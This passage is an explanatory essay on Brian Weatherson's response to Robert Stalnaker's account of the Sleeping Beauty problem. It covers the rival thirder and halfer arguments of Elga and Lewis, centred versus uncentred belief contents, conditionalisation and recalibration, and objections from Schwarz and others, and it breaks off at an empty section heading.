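# Brian Weatherson on Robert Stalnaker's Account of the Sleeping Beauty Problem

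## The Sleeping Beauty problem and centred worlds, 1979 to 2007

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology about how confident someone should be in an event when she has lost track of the time. It has become a standard test for theories of self-locating belief, which is belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. In 2008 Robert Stalnaker applied his own theory of such belief to the puzzle in a book, *Our Knowledge of the Internal World*. In *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, Brian Weatherson (2011) liked the theory and agreed with Stalnaker's answer to the puzzle, but thought that one of Stalnaker's arguments for it failed. The dispute grew out of two earlier answers, by Adam Elga and David Lewis, and out of a theory of belief that Lewis had proposed two decades before either.

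### The puzzle

In Weatherson's version, experimenters explain the whole procedure to Beauty on Sunday and toss a coin she knows is fair. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, she sleeps until Wednesday. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of the Monday awakening and wake her again on Tuesday. Either way, they wake her on Wednesday and the game ends. When Beauty wakes on Monday, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be at that point? A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

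Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, introduced the puzzle to the philosophical literature. His set-up differs slightly from Weatherson's in that a drug erases Beauty's memory of every awakening, after heads as well as after tails. Weatherson drops the erasure after heads. He expects this to make no difference to most analyses, but it means that on Wednesday Beauty always remembers her latest awakening, which his own argument uses. Stalnaker named the problem, having come across examples of the kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

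The quick argument for one half is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and she has learned nothing that could change it, since she knew all along that she would wake up. The quick argument for one third is that if the experimenters ran the game many times, about a third of all the awakenings would follow heads, so Beauty should have credence 1/3 that her current awakening is one of those. People who give these answers are called halfers and thirders. Weatherson describes this as a clash between dynamic considerations, about how a credence should develop from an earlier one, and static considerations, about which credence fits Beauty's current evidence, and a good answer has to satisfy both.

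### Credence, chance and change of mind

Credences obey the rules of probability, so someone with credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow should have credence 0.2 that it will not. The traditional rule for changing them is conditionalisation. When someone learns some evidence E and nothing more, her new credence in a claim A should equal her old credence in A conditional on E:

Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A | E) = Cr_old(A and E) / Cr_old(E)

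*The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) illustrates conditionalization with a woman who knows that someone has thrown a fair die and then hears that it came up odd. Her credence was 1/6 in a three and 1/2 in an odd number, so her credence in a three rises to 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

The puzzle also involves the Principal Principle, which Lewis set out in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* in 1980 and which ties credence to objective chance. Someone who is sure that a coin has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads should have credence 1/2 in heads, even if the same coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. The principle does not apply when she has what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome other than through its chance, such as a trustworthy report of how the toss came out.

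Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle ties present credence to expected future credence. A juror who is certain that tomorrow, with no further evidence, she will have credence 0.7 in the defendant's guilt should have credence 0.7 now. Elga uses a restricted form of the principle, which applies only if the person expects neither new information nor a cognitive mishap in the meantime.

### One third: Elga's argument

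When Beauty wakes, she has three possibilities to consider. If the coin landed heads, it must be Monday, and if it landed tails, it could be either Monday or Tuesday. Elga argues, without relying on long-run frequencies or bets, that she should have the same credence in each.

Elga begins with the two tails possibilities. Suppose someone told Beauty that the coin had landed tails. She would then know that it was either Monday or Tuesday. The two days feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world hold on both, since only her position in time differs. Elga thinks even a very restricted principle of indifference would require her to divide her credence equally between them. Her credences after learning that the coin landed tails are the ones she already has conditional on tails, so on waking she should give Monday-and-tails and Tuesday-and-tails the same credence.

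Next he compares heads and tails on Monday. Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so the experimenters do not need the result until Monday night. They could toss the coin before or after waking her, and her credence in heads on waking should not depend on which they do. So suppose that they toss it on Monday night, and that she knows this. If she now learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. Conditional on its being Monday, then, heads and tails are equally credible, so Monday-and-heads gets the same credence as Monday-and-tails. All three possibilities therefore have equal credence. Their credences sum to 1, and heads is true in just one of them, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

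The conclusion conflicts with Reflection, as Elga accepted. On Sunday Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads but is certain that she will have credence 1/3 on Monday. She suffers no mishap in between, because the drug takes effect only after the Monday awakening. She also receives no new information in Elga's sense, which is evidence that rules out a possible world. He says the change is that she now counts her own position in time as relevant to whether the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is 1/2 conditional on its being Monday and 0 conditional on its being Tuesday. Her credence is 2/3 that it is Monday and 1/3 that it is Tuesday, so the weighted average is 1/3. The arithmetic is right, but it takes the waking credences as given, and a halfer will want to know what rule leads to them from her Sunday credences. Elga concluded that the puzzle raises a new question about how a rational person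 should update her beliefs.

### One half: Lewis's reply

In his 2001 reply, Lewis agreed that Monday-and-tails and Tuesday-and-tails deserve equal credence, but disagreed about Monday-and-heads. He argued that only new evidence about the coin could change Beauty's Sunday credence of 1/2 in heads, and that waking gives her none, since she was certain to wake at least once however the coin fell. Her credence in Monday-and-heads is therefore 1/2, and her credence in each of the two tails possibilities is 1/4.

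When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday-and-tails and conditionalises, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. If the experimenters have yet to toss the coin, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads that evening. This seems to clearly violate the Principal Principle. Lewis replied that the principle does not apply because learning that it is Monday gives Beauty inadmissible evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

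| Beauty's credence | Elga | Lewis in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and heads, on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday and tails, on waking | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday and tails, on waking | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Elga, a thirder, and Lewis, a halfer, both hold that learning that it is Monday should raise Beauty's credence in heads by one sixth. They disagree about whether her credence should be 1/2 before or after she learns this. Elga argues from the Principal Principle that it should be 1/2 afterwards, while Lewis argues that it should be 1/2 beforehand because credence should not change without relevant evidence.

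Lewis's choice is the harder one to accept when Beauty learns that it is Monday. An experimenter who also knows the day should surely have credence 1/2 that the coming toss will land heads, yet on Lewis's view Beauty should have credence 2/3. His answer also violates Reflection in some variants of the story. If Beauty knows on Sunday that someone will tell her the day on Monday, she can foresee that her credence in heads will then rise to 2/3, although the announcement will not rule out any possible world.

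### Beliefs about who and when one is

In both arguments, Beauty can have a credence in "it is Monday" and can conditionalise on it. On a standard view, what we believe are propositions, and a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It is Monday" does not fit that view. If the coin landed tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday in the same world, so knowing which world is actual would not tell her what day it is.

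In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) had argued that much of what we believe is of this kind. His best-known example concerns two gods who know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, because he already knew every true one. The same can happen with time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he spends the night of 13 to 14 February 1978 lying awake and wondering what time it is, and still wonders.

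Lewis concluded that the content of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself. The god who finds out where he lives ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Equivalently, the content is a set of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked in them. Lewis traced this formulation to W. V. Quine. Weatherson represents each centred world as a triple of a world, an agent and a time. To believe that it is Monday is to believe that the triple of one's own world, oneself and the present moment is in the set of triples whose time falls on a Monday. Beliefs about the world at large are a special case, in which the content includes either all of a given world's centres or none of them.

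One natural reply to the example appeals to haecceities. A haecceity is the property of being this very thing, whatever its other qualities. Someone who believes in haecceities can say that the story of the gods involves two possible worlds, exactly alike in quality, in which the gods have traded places. Each god would then be ignorant of an ordinary proposition, the one specifying which of those worlds is actual. Lewis objected that even if the god on the tallest mountain knew which world was actual, he would still not know which of its two mountains he lived on. He would know the proposition that his words "I am on the tallest mountain" express, but he would not know that they express it. Stalnaker's alternative to Lewis, on which belief contents are uncentred, is related to the haecceitist reply.

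### Why conditionalisation breaks down

Lewis also asked what would happen to decision theory if centred worlds replaced worlds throughout, and answered "very little". This was too optimistic, because once Beauty is certain on Sunday evening that it is Sunday, conditionalisation can never make her less certain. Let A be the claim that it is Sunday. Her credence in A is 1, so for any evidence E with credence above 0, her credence in A and E together equals her credence in E alone. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1, and she stays certain of A. If the evidence is that it is Monday, the formula gives no answer, because her credence in that was 0 and one cannot divide by zero.

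Conditionalisation suits questions whose answers stay the same, like the atomic number of lead, but "It is Sunday" is true on one day and false the next. Meacham (2008) points out in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs* that this difficulty arises even without exotic drugs, for anyone who watches an accurate clock go from 9:00 to 9:01. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Lewis came to recognise the difficulty in a 1996 footnote.

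If contents are centred, conditionalisation breaks down for the change from Sunday to Monday, which is the change the halfer's quick argument concerns. Once Beauty is awake and unsure of the day, she can conditionalise on "it is Monday" without giving up any certainty, and both Elga and Lewis have her do so. The idea that credence should stay the same when nothing surprising happens may still be right, but it needs support other than conditionalisation.

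Philosophers responded with several rival updating rules. Titelbaum's framework, for example, permits conditionalising between two times only if the person has lost no certainty from the first to the second. Where possible, it replaces claims about "now" with claims whose truth does not change, such as "it is afternoon when I wake for the second time". He concluded that Beauty should lower her credence in heads on waking.

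A small case of Meacham's shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Someone thinks she may be in world A or world B, with two possible positions in each, and gives each position credence 1/4. Then she rules out one of the positions in A. If she spreads its credence evenly over the three remaining positions, her credence in A falls to 1/3. If she first sets her credence in the worlds and then divides it among the positions within each, her credence in A stays at 1/2, since she has not ruled out either world. Meacham prefers a rule of the second kind, which keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and after she learns that it is Monday, so she agrees with Lewis about the awakening and with Elga about the toss to come.

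Weatherson observed that the thirders' new rules were all considerably more complex than the conditionalisation he and his colleagues had learned. He found Stalnaker's account attractive partly because it reached the answer of one third while keeping most of the old rule.

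## Stalnaker's account of Sleeping Beauty, 2008

Stalnaker agreed with Elga that Beauty's credence in heads should be one third, but he objected to how both sides represented her uncertainty. In *Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, Stalnaker (2009) compared the puzzle to Newcomb's problem, a case in decision theory where philosophers also mostly favor one of two answers. In both, he wrote, "the real interest is in the frameworks" that philosophers construct to treat the problem. Much of the debate about Beauty had used one framework for self-locating belief, and he wanted to question its assumptions.

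### Centred worlds without centred contents

Stalnaker keeps centred worlds but uses them differently from Lewis. Lewis holds that what a person believes is a set of centred worlds, while Stalnaker holds that it is a set of worlds with no person or time marked in them. In Stalnaker's account, the centres link a believer, at the time of her belief, to the worlds that she thinks may be actual, and they mark where in each of those worlds she takes herself to be.

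Roberts, reviewing Stalnaker's later book *Context* (2014), sets out the formal model as a relation between centred worlds. Person A, at time t in world w, stands in this relation to person B, at time t* in world w′, when A's beliefs at t leave open that she is B at t* in w′. Lewis could accept all of that. Stalnaker adds the condition that if a thinker's beliefs leave a world open, they leave open only one position in it for her. In symbols, where each c is a person and a time, if (c, w) is related to both (c′, w′) and (c″, w′), then c′ = c″. Anyone who is unsure who she is or what time it is must therefore be unsure which world is actual.

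The condition seems false of Beauty, because if the coin landed tails, she wakes twice in the same world and cannot tell which awakening this is. Stalnaker answers that there are two tails worlds. Call her current awakening *a*. In one tails world, *a* happens on Monday and another awakening just like it follows on Tuesday. In the other, *a* happens on Tuesday, after the other awakening. The two worlds are qualitatively identical and differ only in which day *a* happens, so the account needs haecceities. Stalnaker concedes this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

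Weatherson gives a simplified version of the model that makes the extra structure visible. It starts with a world of Lewis's kind, without haecceities, and adds a function that assigns a location to each haecceity that matters in the context. Someone who sees a kiss and wonders who the woman is, who the man is and when they are kissing can think of each possibility as a quadruple of a world, a woman, a man and a time. Stalnaker regards such structured items simply as worlds. Weatherson thinks one can use the model without deciding whether they are.

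When Beauty wakes on Monday and says "It is Monday", she expresses the proposition M, that a is on Monday. Unlike "Monday is Monday", M is not trivial, and if it is true on Monday, it is still true on Thursday. Anyone who can think about a can believe or dispute M, even without a description that fits only a. Weatherson acknowledges a drawback. The same words on Tuesday would express a proposition about a different awakening, so in a sense Beauty does not know what she believes until she knows what day it is.

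Stalnaker gave a more familiar example in *the possible worlds hedgehog*, his interview with Richard Marshall. In *The Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy says that she is not in Kansas anymore. This rules out a possibility in which a particular person, who was in Kansas and is now having certain experiences, is still there. Her thought is self-locating because she is that person. On Stalnaker's view, this is a fact about how Dorothy is connected to the content of her thought, and the content itself is impersonal.

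On this account Lewis's two gods are impossible, since a god who knew which world was actual would also know which god he was. Lewis objected to haecceities because a god might know the proposition that his words express without knowing that they express it. Wolfgang Schwarz (2015) discusses a case in *Stalnaker on self-location II* that suggests how Stalnaker can answer. An amnesiac called Lingens believes that he is someone else, Gustav Lauben, and says "I am sad". In the worlds that fit his beliefs, Lauben produces that very utterance and is sad. So Lingens expresses the belief that whoever is producing this utterance is sad, and who is producing it is an ordinary fact that differs from world to world. Likewise, a god who does not know which proposition his words express is ignorant of a fact about those particular words, so he does not know which world is actual.

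### Weatherson's case against Lewis's model

Weatherson mainly objects that Lewis's model treats doubts about oneself as special when they resemble doubts about other people and other times. Andy Egan, who follows Lewis here, had observed that he could believe that his own pants were on fire without believing that Egan's were, and could hope that someone would turn a fire extinguisher on him now without hoping that they would turn it on Egan at 5:41pm. Weatherson imagines watching the incident later on videotape. A viewer can believe of the man on screen that his pants are on fire without believing that Egan's are, and can hope for an extinguisher at that moment without hoping for one at 5:41pm. A centre marks the believer and the present moment, and the viewer has no doubt about either.

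A Lewisian can reply to this with a common view, described by Torre and Weber in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, that a thought about "that thing" amounts to a thought about the thing I am now pointing to. "That man" would then be the man I am now watching, so the content is centred again.

Weatherson's other example is harder to treat in this way. Someone wakes in the night and comes to believe that it is midnight, but in the morning he judges that he may have been wrong. On Lewis's model, the content of the original belief was the set of centred worlds whose time is midnight. His doubt in the morning must have a different content, since he knows it is no longer midnight. Weatherson thinks a Lewisian can at best describe the earlier belief and say that the belief fitting the description may not have happened at midnight. But the description may fit more than one belief if the person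 has forgotten several similar ones, or none if he misremembers the circumstances. On Stalnaker's model, he doubts in the morning exactly what he believed in the night, a proposition about that moment. Weatherson admits that a Lewisian could complicate the description, or deny that people really have beliefs about their earlier beliefs in the awkward cases. He expects the argument to develop like the old one about whether names are disguised descriptions, so the example is more a reason to explore Stalnaker's model than a refutation of Lewis's.

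Weatherson also has a more general reason, which is that he would like one treatment for both doubt about whether I am that man and doubt about whether this man is that man. If identity is necessary, a claim that one thing is identical to another is true in every possible world or in none, so a set of worlds cannot represent someone's doubt about it. Lewis's centres help only with the first kind of doubt. Weatherson thinks one of Stalnaker's key insights is that both kinds can be treated the same way.

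Stalnaker's *Context* applies the framework to a case of the second sort, a story by the philosopher Mark Richard. A woman in a phone booth is talking to a man and watching a man wave at her. They are the same man, but she does not realise it, and he does not realise that he is talking to the woman he is waving at. She tells him that the man waving at her thinks she is in danger, and adds that he, the man on the phone, does not. Both statements seem true, although she is talking about one man and one woman throughout. In Roberts's reconstruction of the solution, the woman attributes to the man a world with two women, one on the phone who is safe and another he is waving at who is in danger, and her word "I" can refer to either. Roberts finds the basic insight correct but the details missing, since Stalnaker does not say how a hearer can tell which woman she means.

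### From Sunday to Monday

Uncentred contents remove the problem that conditionalisation had with the passing of time. On Sunday evening, Beauty is certain that it is Sunday. On Stalnaker's account, she is certain that that particular evening is on a Sunday. This is still true on Monday, so she can go on believing it and doesn't have to give up a certainty.

On waking, however, she does acquire the ability to think about a, which she lacks on Sunday. On Sunday she can describe in general terms how the game might go, but, as Clare Batty explains in her review of Stalnaker's 2008 book, she can distinguish in thought between a world in which today is Monday and one in which it is Tuesday only once she wakes. So on Sunday she has no credence in M, not even a credence of zero, and the formula for conditionalisation requires one.

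Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads. H and M divide the possibilities into four cells, which Weatherson calls worlds for short. On Sunday Beauty cannot tell apart the two worlds in which H is true, or the two in which it is false. She can only give 1/2 to each pair.

When Beauty wakes, she becomes acquainted with a, so she can now distribute her credence over all four cells, which Stalnaker calls recalibrating. She also knows that "H and not-M" is false, because this awakening could not have been on Tuesday if the coin had landed heads, so she conditionalises on its falsehood. If she recalibrates by giving each cell a credence of 1/4, conditionalising leaves three cells with equal credence, and her credence in heads is 1/3.

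| Cell | Equal quarters | After ruling out the second cell | Rival recalibration | After ruling out the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and M | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H and not-M | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not-H and M | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| not-H and not-M | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Weatherson offers the rival recalibration in the table on the halfer's behalf. Beauty knew the rules on Sunday, so perhaps she should never give "H and not-M" any credence. Conditionalising on its falsehood then changes nothing, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

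The general case shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that recalibrating leaves Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2, as both versions do, and that she gives "H and not-M" credence x. That leaves 1/2 − x for "H and M". When she rules out "H and not-M", the remaining cells have a total credence of 1 − x, so her new credence in heads is

(1/2 − x) / (1 − x)

With x = 1/4, this is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. With x = 0 it is 1/2, and with x = 1/8 it is 3/7. The result falls as x rises, so the recalibration determines which answer between 0 and 1/2 conditionalisation gives.

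The two recalibrations also reproduce the rest of the disagreement between Elga and Lewis. If Beauty learns that it is Monday and conditionalises, equal quarters give her Elga's credence in heads, and the rival recalibration gives her Lewis's. So a halfer can accept everything in Stalnaker's framework except the choice of x.

It isn't obvious why x should be more than zero, since Beauty knew all along that heads would mean no Tuesday awakening. As soon as she can think of a as an awakening in the game, she can work out that "H and not-M" is false. To get 1/3, she has to set that knowledge aside while she recalibrates and bring it back immediately afterwards. That may be a reasonable way to separate what she gains by being able to think about a from what she knows about a, but Stalnaker needs an argument for it, and for equal quarters in particular. The argument Weatherson discusses comes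 from a companion example called Sleeping Ugly.

Batty raises a related doubt. Some of what Stalnaker writes about Beauty suggests that she only gains a new way of representing possibilities she could already describe, and Batty thinks this is much weaker than the claim that she gains information by ruling some out. In Weatherson's version, Beauty both gains the ability to think about a and then rules out "H and not-M". This answers the halfer who says that Beauty learns nothing on waking, but it lowers her credence in heads only if x is greater than zero.

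The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general consensus that, whatever one's theory of self-locating belief, conditionalisation needs to be amended or supplemented. Stalnaker supplements it with recalibration. This addition is small compared with some of its rivals, but the whole dispute over one half and one third is now about how to recalibrate.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz prefers Lewis's model. He first objects to the rule that someone who knows which world is actual must also know her place in it. He allows that haecceities give Stalnaker a natural way to handle a case like Beauty's, but thinks they do not help with a thinker who has no information yet. Suppose two ideally rational agents, A and B, start out knowing nothing and learn until they know everything, including who they are. At the end, A's beliefs leave open only world w with A at the centre, and B's leave open only w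 with B at the centre. By Stalnaker's condition, A's beliefs can never have left open being B in w, even before A had any evidence, because A would then have had two possible positions in one world. Schwarz asks how A could have ruled this out. He once read Stalnaker as giving each thinker infallible access to her own haecceity, which would explain it, but he has withdrawn that reading. He now explains it by saying that Stalnaker's centres do not stand for possibilities at all, so a thinker cannot have an opinion, or be undecided, about where she is in a given world.

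Schwarz finds this hard to believe, and hard to reconcile with Stalnaker's remark in 2008 that one cannot infer where one is in the world from an objective description of it. He expects Stalnaker to dismiss agents without information as science fiction, but replies that such agents are central to attractive versions of Bayesian epistemology. Stalnaker has a principled reason for dismissing them. He told Marshall that it is "a utopian fantasy" to think we can first lay out the possible worlds, independently of any facts, and then ask which is actual. He thinks we can describe possibilities only with the things and properties we find around us. For example, on Sunday Beauty cannot think about a.

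Intuitions about the two gods do not settle the matter either. Stalnaker questioned whether the gods could be agents given their ignorance. Torre and Weber think the story survives his doubts, and answer that the gods need only have a location. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, by contrast, calls it intuitively plausible that such gods are impossible.

In *Context*, Stalnaker gave an argument for the rule, which he regarded as a decisive one. Suppose I know that I face the same choice on Monday and Tuesday, but not which day it is. When I decide, I settle what I do in every situation I might be in. If Monday and Tuesday were two positions in one world, I would seem to be deciding what to do on the other day as well, which is absurd. Schwarz replies that Stalnaker seems to consider only four possibilities. If the choice is between left and right, there are eight, since each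 specifies what I do on Monday, what I do on Tuesday and which day it is. Deciding to go left today eliminates the four in which I go right today. The remaining four leave open what I do on the other day. In two of them I go left on both days, and these differ only in whether today is Monday or Tuesday, so a Lewisian can allow the kind of ignorance that Stalnaker forbids without distorting the decision. The reply seems right, and it leaves the rule dependent on Stalnaker's broader view of content.

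Schwarz's second objection concerns action. Two people want to meet, and both know that to do so the first must turn left and the second must turn right. They have the same uncentred beliefs and desires, but they act differently. Lewis's model explains this easily, because each ascribes a different property to himself. Stalnaker agrees that an impersonal description of what people believe leaves something out. According to Léa Salje's review of the 2016 collection *About Oneself*, he says in his chapter, "Modeling a Perspective on the World", that one can show this without any example of ignorance. His model does distinguish the two people, since each is linked to a different centre in the worlds they both believe in. But Schwarz objects that Stalnaker never explains how these links guide choice. Standard decision theory derives choices from beliefs and desires, so Stalnaker would have to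 revise it to include the links as well. He could presumably do so, but Lewis does not need that revision.

The links matter more obviously in reports of beliefs about beliefs, like the woman's remarks in the phone booth. Schwarz suspects that even there one could drop the centres and just say whom "I" refers to in each world. The reports also raise other problems. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* adds a simple semantics to Stalnaker's models, on which a name just stands for its bearer. This semantics handles the case of an amnesiac Lingens who knows that he is hungry without knowing that Lingens is. But it also makes some sentences of the form "if S knows that p, then p" false. The paper attributes this to "I" changing its reference inside the report, but finds that principles about knowing what one knows, one of which Stalnaker accepts, fail for other reasons.

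Finally, Schwarz thinks that Stalnaker underrates what Lewis's model can do. Stalnaker wrote in 2008 that it has "no resources" for relating the beliefs of different people, or of one person at different times. His own model makes this look simple. When Lingens says that he is sad and someone believes him, they believe the same thing, and if Lingens remembers it tomorrow he will still believe it. In *The essential contextual* (2011), Stalnaker made communication the main motive for his view, pointing out that even the amnesiacs in philosophers' examples can talk with others about who they might be. Lewisians have since developed several accounts of how people with centred beliefs can communicate. On one, the hearer infers a related content centred on herself instead of adopting the speaker's centred content. Schwarz considers the Lewisian accounts simpler and more powerful than Stalnaker's,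 which has to calibrate the contents of different thinkers against each other. Clas Weber, in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication*, argued that Stalnaker's proposal fails. In his 2016 chapter replying to Weber, Stalnaker claimed less than he had in 2008. He still thought that his view made communication easier to represent, but he allowed that a different account might also explain how thinkers calibrate their beliefs.

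## Weatherson's defence and criticism of the account, and Stalnaker's reply, 2010 to 2011

Weatherson wrote his paper for a symposium on Stalnaker's book. He first used Stalnaker's framework to defend thirders in general, then questioned the choice of equal quarters. Thirders violate Reflection, as Elga accepted. C. S. Jenkins and Joseph Halpern had both argued that this is the same sort of mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem.

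### The comparison with Monty Hall

In Weatherson's version of Monty Hall, someone is in one of three states, thinks them equally likely and guesses which one she is in. An experimenter then names a state that is neither her actual state nor her guess, and tells her she is not in it. If she simply conditionalises on what he tells her, her credence that she guessed correctly rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The rise would be the same whichever state he named, so she could have predicted it before he spoke.

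The standard remedy is to conditionalise on his having said this, as well as on what he said. Suppose she guessed the first state and he ruled out the third, choosing at random if he had a choice. He had to name the third if she is in the second state, but could have named either the second or the third if she is in the first. His statement was therefore half as likely if she is in the first state as if she is in the second, so her credence in the first stays at 1/3.

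Weatherson replies that Beauty, unlike the guesser, has to violate Reflection somewhere. On Wednesday she remembers her latest awakening, which he again calls *a*, and the three possibilities she considered then. She also knows that if the coin landed tails, her latest awakening was on Tuesday. So she can now rule out the possibility that *a* was on Monday and the coin landed tails. Weatherson thinks she should conditionalise on this, because nobody has interfered with her memory since *a*.

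If she has Lewis's credences on waking, her credence in heads on Wednesday is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. She could have predicted this on Sunday, when her credence was 1/2. If she instead gives each of the three possibilities credence 1/3 on waking, her credence in heads on Wednesday is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, as it was on Sunday. For her credence in heads to be 1/2 both on waking and on Wednesday, Monday-and-heads and Tuesday-and-tails must each have credence 1/2 on waking, so Monday-and-tails must have credence 0.

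| On waking: Monday-heads, Monday-tails, Tuesday-tails | Heads on Sunday | Heads on waking | Heads on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (Elga) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the last row satisfies Reflection throughout, and Weatherson calls the zero in that row "bizarre". Beauty would be certain that she was not waking on Monday after tails, although she knew on Sunday there was a 50% chance that she would.

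The argument works against Lewis, who lets Beauty conditionalise on evidence about what day it is, but not against Meacham's rule, on which her credence in heads changes only if she rules out a world. If worlds have no haecceities, learning on Wednesday that a was not Monday-and-tails does not rule out any world, so her credence in heads can stay at 1/2 throughout. On Stalnaker's account this discovery does rule out a world, and she has to conditionalise on it. A halfer who accepts Stalnaker's framework therefore cannot appeal to Reflection against thirders.

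### Why Reflection fails

Weatherson explains the failure with a result from R. A. Briggs, who showed in 2009 that conditionalising guarantees Reflection only if people know both what is part of their evidence and what is not. Weatherson finds both requirements implausible, and the second is easier to doubt. If evidence has to be true, someone who reasonably believes something false may mistake it for part of her evidence.

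He illustrates this with a model that Timothy Williamson based on work by Hyun Song Shin. Someone is in one of three states, s1, s2 or s3, and assigns credence 1/3 to each. An experiment will give her evidence that depends on her state, and she knows in advance how the experiment works.

| Her state | What her evidence rules out | Her credence in s2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | s3 | 1/2 |
| s2 | s1 and s3 | 1 |
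| s3 | s1 | 1/2 |

She knows beforehand that her credence in s2 will rise from 1/3 to at least 1/2, whatever state she is in. Yet she learns nothing false and conditionalises correctly. In s1 she has no evidence against s1, but she cannot tell that she lacks it, since for all she knows she is in s2, where she would have it. If she could tell, she would work out that she was in s1. Weatherson sees nothing obviously irrational here, and no clearly better way for her to update. He adds that the well-known wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem is right for someone who learns that she is not in a certain state without learning that she knows it.

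Beauty's ignorance comes earlier, on Sunday. When she wakes, she can know exactly what her evidence is, namely that "H and not-M" is false. On Sunday she did not know this, and she could not have recognised that she did not, because she could not yet think about a. Weatherson concludes that on Sunday she does not know what evidence she lacks, and that Reflection fails as it does when people lack this knowledge later.

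This explains how Beauty could violate Reflection without being irrational, but not why her credence should change as thirders say. If she recalibrates as halfers propose, she gains the same ability to think about a, but her credence in heads stays at 1/2. Weatherson accepts that he has not yet given a positive argument for 1/3.

Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, offers an explanation that does not depend on new thoughts. If a person is certain to receive exactly one of several pieces of evidence, her present credence is the average of her possible later credences, weighted by the probability of each piece. So if one piece would lower her credence, another must raise it. But this doesn't hold if she might receive no evidence. Russell imagines asking a friend to wake him tonight only if he is popular. He may wake to good news tonight, but he will not get bad news before morning.

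Beauty's position is similar, as a comparison with a bystander shows. He stays awake on both days, has also lost track of the date, and starts with a credence of 1/4 in each combination of coin result and day. He has a 3/4 chance of seeing Beauty awake, which lowers his credence in heads to 1/3, and a 1/4 chance of seeing her asleep, which raises it to 1. His expected credence is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as his initial credence, so he satisfies Reflection. Beauty observes that she is awake whenever she is, but she cannot observe that she is asleep. Russell cites a passage in Stalnaker's 2008 book that makes a similar comparison. Seeing Beauty awake clearly gives the bystander evidence against heads, so it is hard to maintain that Beauty learns nothing relevant from the same fact. However, his exact credence of 1/3 again depends on starting with 1/4 in each combination.

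### Sleeping Ugly

Stalnaker's companion example, Sleeping Ugly, seems to support that starting point. The experimenters wake Ugly on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and erase his memory in between. When he wakes, he can think about his current awakening for the first time, just as Beauty can, but he cannot say, as she can, "If the coin landed heads, this is Monday."

Suppose Ugly should have credence 1/4 in each of the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. He has ruled nothing out, so these credences come from recalibration alone. If Beauty should recalibrate in the same way, she also starts with credence 1/4 in each, and ruling out "H and not-M" gives her credence 1/3 in heads.

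Weatherson says only that Stalnaker's example "suggests" this argument. He directly attributes to Stalnaker the more modest point that Beauty knows something on waking that Ugly does not, so there is a reason for her credence in heads to change. One could accept this without accepting equal quarters, since any positive credence in "H and not-M" would produce some change.

Weatherson rejects the premise about Ugly. He agrees that Ugly has no reason to favour any of the four possibilities, but denies that Ugly therefore has a reason to treat them equally. He compares Ugly to someone who has no reason to give more to one worthy charity than to another. She cannot afford a large gift to each of thousands of charities, and administrative costs would use up small gifts. If she had to treat all the charities equally, she would have to give nothing. Weatherson thinks this is a bad argument for giving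 nothing, because sometimes we just have to choose arbitrarily.

The comparison shows that equal treatment does not follow automatically. I don't think it shows much more, because a donor can choose one charity without taking any view about its merits, while a higher credence in Monday would be a view about the date.

Elga and Lewis also both granted equal credence in the two days, at least when the coin has landed tails. Lewis could accept that Ugly should have a credence of one quarter in each possibility and deny that Beauty should recalibrate as Ugly does, because she knows from the rules of her own game that heads rules out Tuesday.

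### The Generalised Thirder Principle

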